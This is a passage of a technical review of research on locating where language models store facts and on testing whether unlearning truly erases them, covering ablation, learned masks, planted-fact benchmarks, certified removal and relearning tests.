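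The average score was 0.11 for formats in which the model produces the answer itself, and 0.21 for those in which it chooses between options or judges a statement. Elhelo and colleagues conclude that recognising an answer depends more on components that other formats share. However, a high score can mean either that removing the target damages other answers or that the search failed to remove the target. A mask that does nothing scores (1 + 0 + 0) / 3, or 0.33, and true-or-false questions averaged 0.25. Reporting the three terms separately is more informative.

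### Recovery through reasoning

The masks also lose part of their effect when the model can use chain-of-thought reasoning, writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Elhelo and colleagues trained their masks on direct answers, then removed the same components and let the model write up to 200 tokens of reasoning. The figures are for Gemma-2-9B and facts about which country a landmark is in.

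| Components removed | Loss of accuracy, direct answer | Loss of accuracy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The mask for the format tested | 20% to 72% | 12% to 30% |
| The most damaging mask for another format | Up to 8% | 11% to 31% |

Removing a set of parameters may erase a fact from the model's direct answers but not from its reasoning. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that the reasoning recalls the fact through components that normally serve other formats, which would explain why removing those components does more harm when the model reasons. The result in the second row could also arise because the damaged model has to produce many more tokens, which gives any damage more chances to affect the answer. Removing random sets of the same size would help distinguish these explanations.

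None of this counts redundant copies, as Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest repeating the search within one format while excluding the components already found, to see whether another necessary and sufficient set turns up. Those components have to be removed before the search is repeated, however, because if two sets are interchangeable, neither is necessary while the other is present. A search that requires necessity would then reject both or merge them into one larger set.

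### Why the size of a mask is only an upper limit

If removing a set of 600,000 weights erases a fact, the smallest set that does so has at most 600,000 weights. It may have far fewer, because gradient descent is not guaranteed to find it. Bayazit and colleagues' results include an example, from an experiment that varied how many of GPT-2 small's layers the search could use. The share of weights removed can be converted into a count.

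| Layers searched | Share removed | Weights removed | Target facts | Control facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 4.4% | 3.7 million | +243 | +11.8 |
| Upper 9 | 2.7% | 1.7 million | +670 | −1.4 |
| Upper 6 | 1.4% | 590,000 | +870 | +0.4 |
| Upper 3 | 0.8% | 170,000 | +1,185 | +4.2 |

The search over all 12 layers could have chosen any set of weights available to the search over the upper three. But it returned a set 22 times as large (3.7 million weights rather than 170,000) that worked less well on both the targets and the controls. The sparsity term probably contributed, because it penalises the share of weights removed, so removing each weight adds a smaller penalty in a wider search. The minimum is far below 3.7 million, and there is no reason to think it is 170,000.

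Researchers can lower the upper bound on the set's size by running the search with several random seeds, keeping the smallest set whose removal erases the fact, and then restoring its weights in groups as long as the model still doesn't give the answer. A different search might still find a smaller set.

A search over millions of weights can also find a solution that the model doesn't normally use. Bayazit and colleagues trained one mask to select weights that could express the facts without the other weights in the upper layers. It selected only 0.2 per cent, but removing them raised perplexity by 84 on the control facts, as well as by 154 on the targets. The researchers warn that such weights may be able to compute the answer without being responsible for it in the intact model. Chang and Bergen found masks for next-token guessing even in models with random weights, although these worked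 less well than masks in trained models. Running the same search on an untrained model is therefore a useful control, because success there would mean that the search had created the behaviour instead of locating it.

A search for an erasing set can suppress the fact without removing the information, because the suppression term rewards any change that makes the right answer unlikely. Suppose "Paris" scores 10 and "Rome" scores 7 because some weights lower the score for "Rome" by 5. Removing those weights raises "Rome" to 12, so the model answers "Rome" even though everything that supports "Paris" is intact. Bayazit and colleagues removed further weights at random, in steps of 0.5 per cent, to test whether their solutions depended on a delicate balance. Small extra removals did not bring the facts back. This makes an accidental cancellation less likely, but the test wouldn't detect whether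 the search had removed weights that lower the scores of rival answers.

Setting weights to zero has the same problems as zero ablation, including the loss of constants that later layers depend on. A researcher who zeroes one component causes such side effects only by accident, but an optimiser choosing among millions of weights can select the weights that produce them. In a layer that computes a sum of weights times inputs, this can be tested by removing a weight w and adding w times its average input to the layer's bias, which is equivalent to mean ablation of that weight. If the fact comes back after this correction, the mask worked at least partly by removing constants rather than information about the fact.

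### Rank-one weight components

A fact that seems to occupy hundreds of thousands of weights may look much more compact in another unit. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, divided GPT-2 small's weight matrices into rank-one components. Each component detects one pattern in the input vector and responds by adding one fixed pattern to the output:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u₇₆₈v₇₆₈ᵀ

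Here W is a weight matrix, and each pair of vectors u and v describes one component. Training finds components that add up to W and favors decompositions that need few components for any given prompt. It tests which components are needed by repeatedly scaling down the apparently unimportant ones by random amounts and measuring how much the output changes.

Christensen and Smith studied two sentences that GPT-2 small completes correctly, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of" with "basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of" with "golf". Completing both sentences required 96 components in total. In the first layer's MLP, two components were active only for Bryant's name and one only for "Woods". They then returned to the original model and removed the corresponding directions from its weights. This substantially lowered the probability of the right sport but left the other sentence and 100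 unrelated facts largely unaffected. For Bryant, the effect was greatest when they removed a direction at both the first and the last name.

A count of one or two directions can't be compared directly with a count of 600,000 weights, because the two measure different things. A weight matrix in GPT-2 small's MLP has 768 × 3,072 entries, or about 2.4 million, and subtracting a rank-one component can change nearly all of them slightly. A mask that can only keep a weight or set it to zero can't reproduce that change by removing just a few weights. The same part of the network can therefore count as one component or as millions of weights, depending on the method.

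The evidence is thin, because Christensen and Smith decomposed the model on only two sentences. They warn that with so little data, training can write new computations into components that the model doesn't otherwise use on those sentences. They added losses computed with only some of the layers replaced at a time, which makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

It is also unclear whether the removed direction holds the link between Woods and golf or helps the model recognise Woods at all. Christensen and Smith favour the first explanation, because the edited model still answered "Tiger Woods" when they asked for the most famous athlete in golf. But his name is the output for that prompt, so the model never has to recognise it in the input. Asking the edited model where Woods was born would be a better test. If it could no longer answer correctly, the direction would be a bottleneck for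 everything the model recalls about him, like the entity cells in Qwen.

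## Testing the measures on models where the storage location is known

Localization methods often disagree about where a model stores a fact, and agreement between two of them does not show that either is right. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, call it circular to treat one method's answer as the true location and score another method against it. The score measures only how well the two methods agree. Two methods that both respond to the subject's name would agree even if the model stored the fact elsewhere.

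Indirect checks have similar weaknesses. One test in *KLoB* (2023), an early benchmark, checks whether a method gives more similar locations for related facts than for unrelated ones, but a method that makes the same mistake on every related fact would pass. Hase and colleagues showed that successfully editing a fact at a location does not confirm that the fact is stored there.

Researchers can test a method by choosing a set of weights, training a new fact into those weights alone, and checking whether the method finds them.

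### Injecting and deleting sentences

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested localization methods this way on GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They took 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, which the models could not have seen in training. For each sentence, they made a fresh copy of the model, picked 1 or 0.1 per cent of the MLP neurons at random, and trained only the output vectors of those neurons until the model reproduced the sentence. A method's score is the share of the trained neurons that it finds.

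Their second benchmark used text that the models had memorised in ordinary training, such as poems, quotations and licence terms. The true storage location of this text is unknown, so they zeroed the neurons that a method selected and measured how much of that text and of other memorised text the model could still reproduce.

The comparison covered five methods. The first zeroes neurons one at a time and ranks them by the damage this causes. The second ranks them by the size of their contribution to the MLP's output. The third, integrated gradients, is the method used to find knowledge neurons. The last two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, learn a mask that keeps as few neurons as possible while still letting the model produce the text. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL with each method selecting 0.1 per cent of the neurons in each layer. The last two columns give falls in accuracy in percentage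 points.

| Method | Injected neurons found | Fall on the target text | Fall on other memorised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 47.5% | 34.6 | 2.4 |
| Slimming | 35.4% | 30.5 | 3.5 |
| Zeroing one neuron at a time | 14.3% | 29.8 | 3.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.8% | 25.8 | 2.2 |
| Size of contribution | 7.5% | 14.8 | 3.0 |
| Random | 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two benchmarks rank the methods in the same order here, and Chang and colleagues report that the rankings agree in general. The agreement is consistent only for the learned masks, which came out ahead in every model. In Pythia 6.9B, ranking by size of contribution found more injected neurons than integrated gradients did (34.0 against 29.3 per cent), but it erased less of the target text (11.5 against 16.9 points). The methods that erased the most were not the most selective. In the same model, zeroing the 0.5 per cent of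 neurons chosen by Hard Concrete lowered the score on other memorised text by 14.7 points, compared with only 4.9 for integrated gradients. Removing the neurons for one postal address often damaged recall of other addresses too, which could mean that the search made an error or that the model uses the same neurons for related text.

The low score for zeroing one neuron at a time is direct evidence of a weakness that the small networks only illustrated. Chang and colleagues suggest that the mask methods do better because they evaluate many neurons together.

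The injection benchmark, though, doesn't test whether a method can estimate how many neurons store a fact, which is the hardest part of measuring spread. The researcher tells each method how many neurons to select. The true number is also uncertain. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not need every neuron they trained, and they reduced the injected share from 1 to 0.1 per cent partly to make unused neurons less likely.

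They also tested spread directly by zeroing about 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL, either across 47 layers or all in one layer. Zeroing neurons across the layers erased more of the target text than zeroing them in any single layer except the first, where the damage extended to all memorised text. They conclude that the model distributes memorised text over many layers. That is likely, but the comparison favours this result because taking 300 neurons from one layer means going much further down that layer's ranking.

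### Planting records in scattered weights

Boglioni and colleagues built a larger testbed, LACUNA, in July 2026. They planted invented personal records in two open models, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3.

Boglioni and colleagues divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and gave each group a mask, a random 5 per cent of the weights that didn't overlap with any other group's. The masks could include any weights except the token vectors, the normalisation layers and the last two layers. The training text contained 3.4 billion tokens about these people and 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary text. Text about a person changed only the weights in their group's mask, while ordinary text changed all the weights. The researchers then trained the last two layers on 150 of the people's profiles, so that the models would answer questions such as "What is her email address?"

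The tests covered email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. For each field, the researchers selected 100 memorised profiles from three of the groups as targets for removal, and 100 from the other three as controls. They then applied three unlearning methods, which change a trained model so that it stops producing chosen information:

- **AlphaEdit** edits MLP output matrices in five early-to-middle layers, building on ROME.
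- **MemFlex** uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to train.
- **SimNPO** trains the model away from the unwanted answers without restricting which weights change.

For comparison, they built an oracle, OracleGrad, which receives the true mask and changes only the weights inside it.

The localization score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the target mask ranks above a randomly chosen weight outside it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The simplest ranking uses the size of each weight's change. Boglioni and colleagues also ranked weights by whether the change reversed what the weight had learned, and by how the change compared with the same method's change in a control model. They reported the best result for each method. The table shows the scores for email addresses in the 1B model.

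| Method | Localization score | Correct tokens, target records | Correct tokens, control records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% |

The other fields and the 7B model gave almost the same localization scores, at most 0.516 for the ordinary methods and at least 0.910 for the oracle. SimNPO therefore suppressed most of the records while changing weights almost regardless of whether they were in the mask.

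### What a score near 0.5 means

A low score can also come from the way the score works. Suppose that a method changes some weights by the same amount and leaves the rest alone. Counting ties as half, the score from the size of the changes is

score = 0.5 + (share changed inside − share changed outside) / 2

A method that changed 3 per cent of the weights inside the mask and none outside would score 0.515, even though every change was in the right place. This doesn't explain SimNPO's score, since SimNPO can change weights anywhere. But a careful edit to the few weights that matter for one record would look like a failure.

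A bigger difficulty is that the masks are scattered at random. Every layer, head and neuron contains about the same share of each mask, so a method that works on whole units cannot isolate the mask. AlphaEdit changes whole matrices and could hardly have scored above 0.5, however well its layers were chosen. The score did not improve when Boglioni and colleagues computed it only within the parts that AlphaEdit and MemFlex can edit, but the masks are scattered at random there too.

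The way gradients are computed makes even SimNPO's result less surprising. In a layer that multiplies weights by inputs, a weight's gradient is its input times the error at its output. Neither depends on whether the weight was free to learn the record, so there is little reason to expect gradient descent to change the weights in the mask more than the others.

LACUNA therefore shows that an unlearning method can suppress a record without concentrating its changes on the weights trained on that record. It does not yet test ablation curves, causal tracing or learned masks as measures of spread, because Boglioni and colleagues scored only where unlearning methods change weights. LACUNA's masks also don't give the true spread of a single record. Each mask covers millions of weights that hold about 200 people's records, and a single email address may depend on a small fraction of those weights.

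### Which records resurfaced

To see whether the records were still recoverable, Boglioni and colleagues repeated the question-answering training on the unlearned models, using records of people outside both the target and control sets. They then prompted each model 200 times and counted how many of the 100 target profiles leaked at least once.

A large share of the target email addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex. Fewer came back after SimNPO, and the oracle leaked the fewest. Boglioni and colleagues take this as evidence that precise changes erase information, while imprecise ones only hide it.

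The numerical fields don't fit that pattern. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, although it scored about 0.52 on localization in the 1B model, where the oracle scored 0.914. MemFlex, with a score of 0.500, leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model. A low score therefore does not mean the records will resurface. In the 7B model, SimNPO also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, so general damage may explain some of its resistance there.

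The comparison with the oracle also lacks a control. OracleGrad uses a different training objective from SimNPO and changes only 15 per cent of the eligible weights, and either difference could affect what resurfaces. The natural control would be to apply OracleGrad's objective to the same number of randomly chosen weights.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) controlled where Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B stored facts about invented authors by training those facts into a random 10 per cent of the MLP neurons' output vectors. They then applied four unlearning methods, either to those vectors or to a different random 10 per cent. Targeting the vectors that stored the facts made no reliable difference to the balance between forgetting the target facts and keeping the others (every p-value was above 0.3). With one method in Llama, the score for this balance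 was 0.619 when unlearning targeted those vectors and 0.625 when it targeted the others.

Lee and colleagues then trained the vectors to reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never seen the target facts. Changing the wrong vectors worked about as well as changing the right ones. This fits the idea that a change in one place can cancel what another place contributes.

The two studies may be compatible, because Lee and colleagues measured what the models could produce after unlearning, not whether further training brought the facts back. Changing the wrong weights could hide a fact while leaving the weights that store it intact. Running the resurfacing attack on Lee and colleagues' two sets of models would test this with the objective and the number of trainable vectors held constant.

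### How planted facts may differ from ordinary ones

A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a known property. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that such a model should reliably show the planted behaviour and stay as capable as the models it stands in for. LACUNA largely meets the second condition, since scores on four general benchmarks changed little after the planting.

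The restriction still affects learning. Models trained without masks memorised more of the records, and masks of 1 or 2 per cent were too small for either model to memorise them usefully. In ordinary training, gradient descent can change any weight, so it may store a fact in structures that a random mask would mostly exclude. Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to models trained in the usual way. Boglioni and colleagues warn that ordinary models may not store memories in one place, and suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that interpretability results on models made for such tests depend strongly on how researchers trained them.

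### Planting the same fact more than once

None of these experiments planted a fact in several places to test whether a method could count those places. The closest precedent is *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026), which tested a method for identifying how information travels inside a model. The method was applied to 16 transformers, each built with one of four known kinds of routing, and correctly identified the routing in 14 without access to the labels. The paper's suggestions for future tests include models with redundant paths.

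A test for stored facts could plant each fact in one, two or four separate sets of neurons:

1. Choose invented facts and assign each one to one, two or four sets of equal size that share no neurons.
2. Train each set from the same base model while every other weight stays fixed. If the sets trained together, the first to learn the fact would leave little error for the others to learn from.
3. Combine the changes in one model, and test every combination of sets by returning the others to their original weights. Four sets give 16 combinations. Keep the fact only if each set is sufficient alone and the answer disappears when all of them are reset.
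4. Match the facts for the margin of the right answer, so that a fact with four copies isn't simply a fact the model recalls more strongly.
5. Have researchers who don't know the number of copies run each measure.

Whole neurons are better than scattered weights here because ablation and tracing can act on them. In preliminary tests, Boglioni and colleagues used masks made of whole neurons and heads, and the models memorised about as much as with scattered weights. A small share of the neurons should be enough, since Chang and colleagues stored a sentence in 0.1 per cent of a model's MLP neurons.

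In the ideal case, any one planted set is enough. If each set counts as one component, the measures should then give the following results.

| Measure | One set | Two sets | Four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets whose removal alone erases the fact | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sets whose restoration alone brings it back | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Smallest erasing set | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Sets that matter more once one is removed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
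| Separate sets found by repeated removal and search | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The fourth row is conditional co-ablation with a single set as the primary set, which misses the backups when there are more than two copies.

The real test is harder because the researchers would start from individual neurons and have to discover the sets. An erasing mask would probably grow with the number of copies, but it could also grow because one copy uses more neurons. The experiment therefore needs facts planted as a single copy in a set four times as large. A measure of redundancy should give 1 for these facts and 4 for facts with four copies.

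The number of copies planted could differ from the true number for two reasons. Half of one set and half of another might together produce the answer, so the researchers should test such mixtures before settling on the correct count. All the copies also rely on the same early layers to process the subject's name. Removing a component in those layers would erase the fact however many copies exist, so the count should cover only the neurons eligible for planting.

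Failure on this test would be more informative than success. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* acknowledges that finding a mechanism is easier in a purpose-built model than in a pretrained one. A measure that can't tell one planted copy from four is therefore unlikely to count the copies of an ordinary fact correctly. Even a measure that passes might fail when the copies overlap or differ in strength.

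## Deciding whether a fact has been removed

A claim that a model no longer contains a fact means that there is no way to retrieve it. Each measurement tests only some ways, because the researcher chooses the prompts, the components and the replacement values. Finding one way that still produces "Paris" disproves the claim, but finding none doesn't prove it, since another prompt or set of components might work.

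A claim of suppression is easier to support than a claim of erasure, because it requires showing only that the model does not express the fact under stated conditions. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), sorts methods by whether they aim for erasure or suppression. A method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices is clearly suppression, since anyone who removes the matrices gets the original model back. The survey suggests that data-protection law may require erasure, while suppression may be enough to stop a model from giving harmful answers. Suppression does seem to be enough for that purpose when people can reach the model only through a company's service, but it offers much less protection if they can download the weights.

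### What a certificate would guarantee

Removal has a formal definition. *Certified removal*, as *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) defines it, requires the treated model to be statistically close to a model that never saw the data. *Hard to Forget* (2021) gives a slightly weaker version:

P(treated model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ

The retrained model is trained from scratch without the removed data, and T is any set of possible models. The probabilities come from randomness in training and removal. In the original definition, δ is 0 and the limit applies in both directions, so the ratio of the two probabilities must lie between e^(−ε) and e^ε. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) explains ε as a limit on how well anyone could tell the two models apart.

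Let T be the set of models that answer "Paris" to at least one of a million prompts, and let ε be 0.1 and δ be 0. If 2 per cent of retrained models would belong to T, at most 2.2 per cent of treated models would. The same reasoning applies if T is instead the set of models that relearn the fact within 50 training steps. The inequality must hold for every T, so a certificate also covers tests that nobody has devised yet.

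However, the guarantee concerns training data, and a fact can appear in many documents. A model certified for the removal of one web page about Paris can still name the capital of France correctly, because thousands of other pages state it. Removing the fact would require removing every document that states or implies it. Even then, a retrained model might infer the answer from other information about France, and so could a perfectly certified model.

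The methods with certificates also apply to much simpler models. *Hard to Forget* describes a method for linear models that adds random noise during training so that small leftover differences can't reveal the removed data. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) covers generalized linear models, which include logistic regression. Retraining from scratch satisfies the definition for any model, but it usually takes too much computation to repeat for every request. For large language models, Ren and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that no theory guaranteed removal and no experiment could conclusively verify it.

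No measure of spread provides the missing bound, because the inequality compares two distributions of models, while an ablation curve or a mask compares one model before and after a change. The measures also use a finite list of prompts and one kind of component, but T can be anything.

Knowing exactly how many routes a fact has is not enough to tell whether it has been removed. An erasing set only has to break each route, so a small one leaves most of the fact's neurons unchanged. Suppose a researcher proves that a fact has exactly two separate routes of 50 neurons each, and zeroes one neuron in each route. The model no longer gives the answer on any prompt, but the other 98 neurons are intact, and a little further training might reconnect them.

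### What each measurement can refute

| Measurement | What it can refute | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | That deleting this component is enough to erase the fact | That the rest of the model lacks the fact, if the answer disappears |
| Ablation curve | That deleting the top-ranked components is enough | How many routes there were, or whether a late collapse is specific to the fact |
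| Causal tracing | That only the layers chosen for an edit carry the fact during a run | Which weights store the fact, or whether an edit erased it |
| Backup search | That the fact has only one route | That no further route exists |
| Learned mask | That the fact has more separate routes than the mask has components, on the prompts tested | That the masked weights contained the fact, or that the others do not |
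| Relearning | That the removal left no usable trace | That no trace remains, if relearning is slow |

Researchers usually run ablation and tracing on the intact model, so a bad result shows that a planned removal would not work. To show that a completed removal failed, they need a test that makes the modified model produce the fact.

A test that tries to recover a fact can also introduce it. Copying activations from the original model into the treated one doesn't show that the treated model still stores the fact, because the copied values may contain the answer. Ren and colleagues describe a similar problem with a recovery test that adjusts a model's input vectors until the right answer comes out. The test could make models produce facts they had never seen. Recovering a fact is therefore evidence against removal only if the same procedure fails on a model that never learned it, or at least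 fails to produce other facts that are new to the treated model.

### How much a clean test is worth

If none of the prompts tried recovers the fact, a researcher can still estimate an upper limit on how often the model leaks it. Suppose a researcher draws 200 prompts independently from a large collection and the treated model leaks the fact on none of them. If the true leak rate across the collection is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^200, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1.5 per cent. The researcher can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the leak rate is below about 1.5 per cent. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 prompts with no leaks.

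A leak rate of 1.5 per cent would still matter to anyone protecting a secret. At that rate, the probability of at least one leak in 100 prompts is 78 per cent.

The limit also applies only to the collection from which the prompts were drawn. Results from two hundred paraphrases of one question are weak evidence about multiple-choice questions, other languages or long conversations, and someone trying to extract the fact won't choose prompts at random. Ren and colleagues cite an attack that optimised additions to the prompt and recovered 54 per cent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge without access to the weights. They also cite a study in which a model that failed a full question answered correctly when given only part of it.

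Tests that record only the model's most likely answer can miss a leak even on the prompts they use. If a treated model gives "Lyon" a probability of 40 per cent and the correct answer, "Paris", 30 per cent, it passes such a test, although nearly a third of sampled answers would be correct. If the answer is a single token, the researcher can read its probability directly, without sampling.

### Suppressing a fact from the wrong place

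Results from Lee and colleagues count against the idea that unlearning works only where a model stored a fact. If it did, successful unlearning would be some evidence that the stored fact was gone. The researchers used three published localization methods to pick the 10 per cent of MLP output vectors that seemed most relevant to a set of facts about invented authors, then applied the same unlearning method either to those vectors or to a random 10 per cent. The score in the table is the area under a curve that plots retained knowledge against forgetting over the unlearning run, so higher is better.

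| Vectors changed | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activations (size of contribution) | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random vectors did better than all three methods in both models. Their lead over WAGLE in Llama was smaller than the variation between random draws, but their leads in OLMo-2 were far larger.

In their experiment with planted facts, targeting the true location gave no reliable advantage either. When unlearning changed the wrong vectors, the vectors that had learned the facts were frozen, so the information was still in the weights. Researchers had proposed one of the scores, extraction strength, as a more reliable sign of knowledge that remains in the parameters, but here it did not distinguish suppressing a fact from changing the vectors that stored it.

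*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that localization does help when the knowledge is in MLPs. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on various tasks and repeatedly measured which connections between components mattered. The important attention components changed a great deal during training, while the important MLP components changed much less. They conclude that the results of a search made before training soon go out of date for skills that depend on attention but stay roughly right for knowledge in MLPs.

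One study applied unlearning to hazardous biology, as an example of knowledge, and to induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern. It measured forgetting as one minus the accuracy on the target task.

| Target | Components trained | Forgetting | Accuracy on another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| Biology | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| Biology | Located | 0.736 | 0.457 |
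| Induction | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Induction | Located | 0.955 | 0.367 |

Training the located components instead of random ones raised forgetting by 2.0 points for biology and by 0.3 points for induction. Both increases are consistent with the argument, but they are small. The biology questions have four options, so a model that guesses would get a forgetting score of 0.75, and training either set of components came close to that.

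The argument is also hard to reconcile with the planted facts, which were entirely in MLP vectors. But Lee and colleagues had put them in random vectors, and knowledge from ordinary training may have a structure that a targeted method can exploit, so the question remains open.

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted synthetic facts through known sets of parameters and built a score that identified the right set almost perfectly (0.981, where 0.5 is chance). But the set that stored the fact was the better place to unlearn it for only 17 of 36 targets, which is about chance. Hase and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between where a fact is stored and where it is best edited.

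### Facts that survive an edit

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether replacing a fact erases it more reliably than training the model to avoid it. They tested ROME and MEMIT, a related method that edits many facts at once over several layers. A typical edit changes the model's output from "Marie Curie discovered radium" to "Marie Curie discovered krypton".

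One study looked for the old facts with a single mask over the edited weight matrix. It trained the mask on 3,000 different edits to make the original answer more probable than the new one, while removing few weights and keeping the model's behaviour close to the original model's. It then applied the same mask to edits of other facts, not used to train it.

| Method and model | Share of the edited layer removed | Original answer beats the new one | Top answer matches the original model's |
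|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Before the mask was applied, the original answer ranked above the new one in at most 7.2 per cent of cases. One mask can't contain the answers for hundreds of facts outside its training set, so the rest of the model must have supplied most of them.

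Holmov and colleagues trace the suppression to attention. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the edited layer's contribution to the answer from 0.13 to 4.55, and later attention layers picked up this unusually strong signal. The MLPs above the edited layer contributed about as much as before. With the mask in place, the excess attention disappeared. Applying the mask during editing lowered ROME's success rate from 98 to 38 per cent. Holmov and colleagues take this as proof that edits need this mechanism, but more than a third still succeeded, so it shows only that most edits do.

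Before any edit, GPT-2 XL gave the original answers an average probability of only 4.5 per cent, so it can't have recalled many of these facts well. In such cases, giving "radium" a higher probability than "krypton" is weak evidence of recall. Checking whether the top answer matches the original model's is a better measure, although it also counts wrong answers that came back.

For the well-known facts among those edited, the result shows that the edits did not erase the originals. It does not show that every edit only suppresses the original fact, because between 18 and 32 per cent of the unseen edits survived the mask. In those cases, either the original fact was gone or the mask failed to uncover it.

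Unlearning methods seem to have the same weakness. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) describes hundreds of "concept vectors", which are parameter vectors that encode particular concepts, in two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use at inference. Ablating the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts. Comparing such vectors before and after an attempted removal is a useful check because it doesn't depend on guessing the right prompt. If a vector hasn't changed, there is strong reason to doubt that the knowledge was erased, though a change doesn't prove erasure because the knowledge may also be stored elsewhere.

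A treated model may learn to recognise the forgotten subject and respond as if it had no information about it. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which this happened, using three groups of invented authors: those the model was meant to remember, those it was meant to forget and those it had never seen. If the facts had been erased, the model's internal vectors for the forgotten authors should have resembled those for the never-seen ones. Instead, they formed a cluster far from both other groups, and better forgetting tended to go with clearer separation. Adding a question about a forgotten author to an ordinary question also made the model worse at answering the ordinary one.

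### How quickly a removed subject comes back

Relearning measures how much a removal method left behind. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove their knowledge of biology, a subject that made up 3.7 per cent of the text.

Their own method confines biology knowledge during training. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parts. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched off the reserved parts so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After training, they zeroed the reserved parts.

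They compared this model with two trained on filtered text. The weak filter dropped articles labelled as biology, and the strict filter also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. A fourth model trained on all the text and was then modified with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal vectors for the unwanted subject in random directions. All four then trained on an equal mixture of biology and other text until they matched an unfiltered model at predicting biology text.

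| Model | Training steps needed | Biology text needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned afterwards with RMU | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million tokens |
| Knowledge confined, then zeroed | 350 | 92 million tokens |

A simple way to summarise such results is

saving = 1 − (steps for the treated model / steps for the never-trained control)

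A saving of 0 means the treated model relearns no faster than a model that never saw the data. With the weak filter as the control, the saving is −8 per cent for the confined model and 85 per cent for RMU, which clearly left most of the biology easy to relearn.

The confined model's slow relearning is encouraging, but general damage can also slow relearning, and the model's loss on ordinary text was slightly worse than that of the filtered models. When Shilov and colleagues started from a less-trained filtered model with the same general loss, the later part of its relearning curve matched the confined model's. The confined model is therefore probably about as free of biology knowledge as the weakly filtered one. Neither filtered model is a perfect control, because articles on other subjects can mention biology. Confinement also has to be in place from the start of training, so it can't help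 with an existing model.

The speed of direct relearning is less informative for a single fact than for a whole subject, because training on the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" would soon teach the fact to any model, whether or not a trace remained. A sharper test is to remove a group of unrelated facts, train the model on half of them and ask it about the other half. The training text doesn't contain the answers to the second half, so a model that had lost those facts could do no better than guess. Ren and colleagues cite work in which forgotten knowledge came back after training on independent facts. Boglioni and colleagues used the same idea in their resurfacing test.

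How much a removal damages other knowledge depends partly on the model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) reused the confinement method to make six models that differed in how separately they represented biology and other subjects (*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*). They applied it for between 0 and 100 per cent of the training steps and did not zero the reserved parts afterwards. In the models with more confinement, the final-layer vectors for biology text were further from those for other text.

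Wybitul and colleagues then ran three unlearning methods on all six models and compared how much performance each model lost on other subjects at the same level of forgetting. Under two of the methods, including RMU, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much as the ordinary model. Under the third, the ordinary model lost about 1.3 times as much as the most separated models, and the error ranges overlapped. They acknowledge that the change in training may have altered more than the separation.

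This kind of entanglement differs from spread, since a fact could depend on many components that nothing else uses. It affects removal because someone who has to protect other knowledge will stop unlearning earlier in an entangled model, and may leave more of the target behind. The experiment doesn't show whether unlearning permanently removed the biology knowledge from the separated models, because it measured their loss after unlearning, not how quickly they relearned it.

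### A procedure for checking a removal

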